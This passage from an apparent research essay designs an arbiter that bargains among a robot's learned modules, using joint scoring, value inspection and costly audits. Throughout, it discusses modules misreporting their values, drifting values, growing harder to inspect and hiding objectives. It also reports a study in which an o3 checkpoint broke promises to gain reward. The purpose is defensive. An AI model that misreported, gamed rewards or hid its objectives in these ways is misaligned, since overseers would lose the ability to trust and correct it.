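The arbiter in Hudson's main theorem uses only the most favourable forecast anyone gave for each route, then picks the best route. If one predictor falsely gives the main corridor 20% while the other honestly gives it 50%, the robot still takes the main corridor, and the first predictor loses 0.22 to its rival. If both give it 20%, either can gain 0.22 by switching to the honest forecast. Exaggerating is worse for a predictor, because giving the basement 80% sends the robot there, and the predictor then loses 0.70 for its false forecast.

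With two or more predictors, honesty is an equilibrium, and the arbiter gets its preferred action in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this result, so a designer is unlikely to choose one by accident. The arbiter can search a large set of plans by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half it should choose from.

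The proofs assume that the predictors all know the same true probabilities. Hudson tested the idea on what the paper acknowledges is a toy problem, with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could exploit the effect of a forecast on the decision. Without joint scoring, models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the benefit to the decision maker levelled off early. With joint scoring, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. Joint scoring also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. The version in which two slightly different forecasts from one model competed removed it faster than just taking away the incentive to manipulate did.

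A predictor loses nothing by misjudging a route that the robot doesn't take, unless the error is large enough for a rival to exploit. That is harmless if the arbiter only wants to find the best route. But when the predictors are modules in a bargain, the arbiter also needs to know what each would get at the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, which it normally avoids. Hudson shows that the arbiter can make honesty strictly better than misreporting for every action it takes with some probability, however small. To check claims about the disagreement point this way, the arbiter would have to let some bargains fail on purpose.

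The other gap is that Hudson's predictors have no objective other than their scores. A delivery module that gains more than 0.70 from a trip through the basement will misreport despite the penalty. It seems better to leave forecasting to separate predictors with no reward for deliveries or clean floors, and to have the arbiter work out what each forecast is worth to each module.

### Reading a module's values

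To do that, the arbiter needs the modules' values, which it can read from their networks, as variance voting does. *Lying in negotiations* also recommends inspection, and where a party's values are hard to discover, it recommends either refusing to bargain with that party or using only procedures that a liar cannot exploit. An arbiter could apply the Nash solution to modules with readable values and draw lots whenever one is opaque. In the hospital timetable, a readable module would then get 0.75 and an opaque one 0.5 on average, so a module would do better by being readable.

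Checking a report against the module's past choices takes less work. For example, the arbiter might sometimes let the delivery module choose freely between all the day hours and all the night hours. The module values the day hours at 0.75 and the night hours at 0.25, but it reported 0.3 and 0.7, which gained it 0.07 under the Nash solution. To make its choices match that report, it would have to choose the night hours and lose 0.5 each time. If free choices come up more often than once in every seven bargains, the module loses more by acting consistently with its misreport than it gains from the bargains.

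This check works well here because every misreport that benefits the module under the Nash solution ranks night above day. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the module also gains by reporting 0.6 and 0.4, which keeps the true order, so a simple choice between day and night would not expose the misreport. The arbiter would need to offer finer choices, such as one between half the day hours and all the night hours. Even then, the choices would show only how the module trades one thing off against another.

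### Auditing some of the reports

A thorough inspection may take long simulations or a close study of a network, so having the arbiter inspect every report would be wasteful. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out when checking is worth the cost. In its model, a principal (here, the designer) must give one indivisible good to one of several agents, all of whom want it. Each agent knows how much the principal would gain by giving that agent the good. The principal can learn this value exactly, at a cost, but cannot charge the agents anything.

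The best rule has a favoured agent and a threshold. The principal takes the value each agent reports and subtracts the cost of checking that agent. If this net value is below the threshold for everyone except the favoured agent, the favoured agent gets the good and the principal checks nobody. Otherwise, the principal checks the agent with the highest net value, who gets the good if the report was true. Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that every optimal rule is essentially of this form or a lottery over such rules. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) later gave a simpler proof that the best rule uses a threshold, in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*.

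To find the threshold, write t for the favourite's value and c for the cost of checking it. Then find the number t* for which

average of t = average of max(t, t*) − c,

and set the threshold at t* − c. There, the principal is indifferent between handing the good to the favourite unchecked and checking the best claim.

Suppose the good is the robot's next hour, its value for each job is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each check reduces the value obtained by c = 0.08. Then t* is √(2c), or 0.4, and the threshold is 0.32. If deliveries are the favourite, they get the hour unchecked whenever the report for scrubbing is below 0.4. Otherwise the arbiter checks the higher report. The hour is then worth 0.61 on average after subtracting for checks, compared with 0.59 if the arbiter always checks the higher report and 0.50 if it never checks. If the arbiter could always choose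 the more valuable job without checking, the average would be 0.67.

 Deliveries win the hour 58% of the time and scrubbing 42%, although the two jobs are equally valuable on average.

A module gains nothing from a false report under this rule. If the scrubbing module reports less than 0.4, the delivery module gets the hour whatever it reports. In every other case, the winner has to pass a check. The rule is therefore strategy-proof without payments. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, because they assume that the arbiter has only the reports to go on.

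Some lies also lose a module nothing, so training doesn't discourage them. A scrubbing module whose hour is worth 0.1 gets nothing whether it reports 0.1 or 0.95, but the higher report makes the arbiter run a check. A small penalty for each failed check would keep reports from drifting this way. A larger penalty would also let the arbiter check less often. If a module gains 1 from a falsely won hour and loses 9 from a failed check, lying leaves it worse off on average once the arbiter checks more than a tenth of the claims. However, Ben-Porath and colleagues assume perfect checks. Real checks are sometimes wrong, so heavy penalties would teach honest modules to understate their values.

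*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies checks made after the award, when the principal can impose only a limited penalty on a winner who lied. With few agents, the principal should choose the highest claim but restrict how high or low claims can go. With many agents, the principal should draw at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and some of those below it. Checking afterwards suits forecasts well because the robot's log records the evidence anyway.

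All else being equal, the best agent to favour is the one that takes the most resources to check, because favouring it saves the most resources. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that an agent may therefore gain by making itself harder to check. In the hospital, becoming the favourite raises a module's share of the hours from 42% to 58%. If training can affect how readable a module's network is, it may make the network harder to read. *Lying in negotiations* recommends disfavouring opaque parties instead, and a designer who expects readability to change during training should probably follow that advice, even if it requires some extra checks.

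### When the values themselves change

If inspection worked perfectly and the arbiter always bargained from a module's actual values, the module could not gain by misreporting them. But it could still gain by changing its values to the ones it would otherwise have falsely reported. For example, a party that benefits from pretending to be furious whenever it loses could benefit instead by actually becoming furious, and an inspector would then find no false report.

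Suppose the delivery module's learned values in the hospital timetable drift from 0.75 for the day hours and 0.25 for the night to 0.6 and 0.4. The arbiter reads the new values correctly and applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Measured by the original reward function, the module now gets 0.78 instead of 0.75, the same as it would have got by lying. It loses nothing elsewhere, because it still chooses the day hours when the choice is its own. If its values drifted to 0.3 and 0.7, it would get 0.83 from the bargain but lose 0.5 each time it chose freely, because it would take the night.

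*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player, and evolution that favours higher payoffs will not remove it. A small distortion barely harms the player's own choices, because those were already close to the best available, but its effect on how others respond can be much larger. Heifetz and colleagues also found that undistorted preferences need not prevail when others observe preferences only imperfectly, so noisy inspection cannot be relied on to eliminate distortion.

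Training could do this to a module if the reward won through the arbiter's choices is also used to adjust the values that the arbiter reads, which is the same condition that lets training inflate Q-values. A designer could also cause it by training many versions of a module and keeping the ones that collect the most reward. Neither process requires the module to plan. A more capable module might also steer the robot into experiences that change the module's values, though nobody seems to have shown this in a system with an arbiter.

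The nearest evidence concerns whole models rather than modules. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke a promise 87% of the time if it had learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, respectively.

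### Tying reports to the original objective

The designer can avoid relying on a module's current values by storing a copy of the original reward function, which only the designer, and not the training process, can change. Predictors forecast the outcome of each plan, and the arbiter applies the stored function to the forecasts. The delivery module's drift to 0.6 and 0.4 then has no effect on the bargain, because the arbiter still uses 0.75 and 0.25.

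This works best for modules like those in the hospital robot, whose objectives exist as code that scores outcomes. If an objective formed inside a large network, there may be no original to store. The designer could try to reconstruct one from training records or from earlier versions of the module, which were presumably worse at hiding their objectives. But if an early version and a late one behave differently, behaviour alone may not show whether the objective changed or the module became better at concealing it.

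A stored function also protects only against later changes. If separate companies supply the modules, a company that knows the arbiter's rule can write the exaggeration into the reward function before anyone copies it. The module's values would then match the specification, and the designer would have to judge from outside the system how much a delivery should count.
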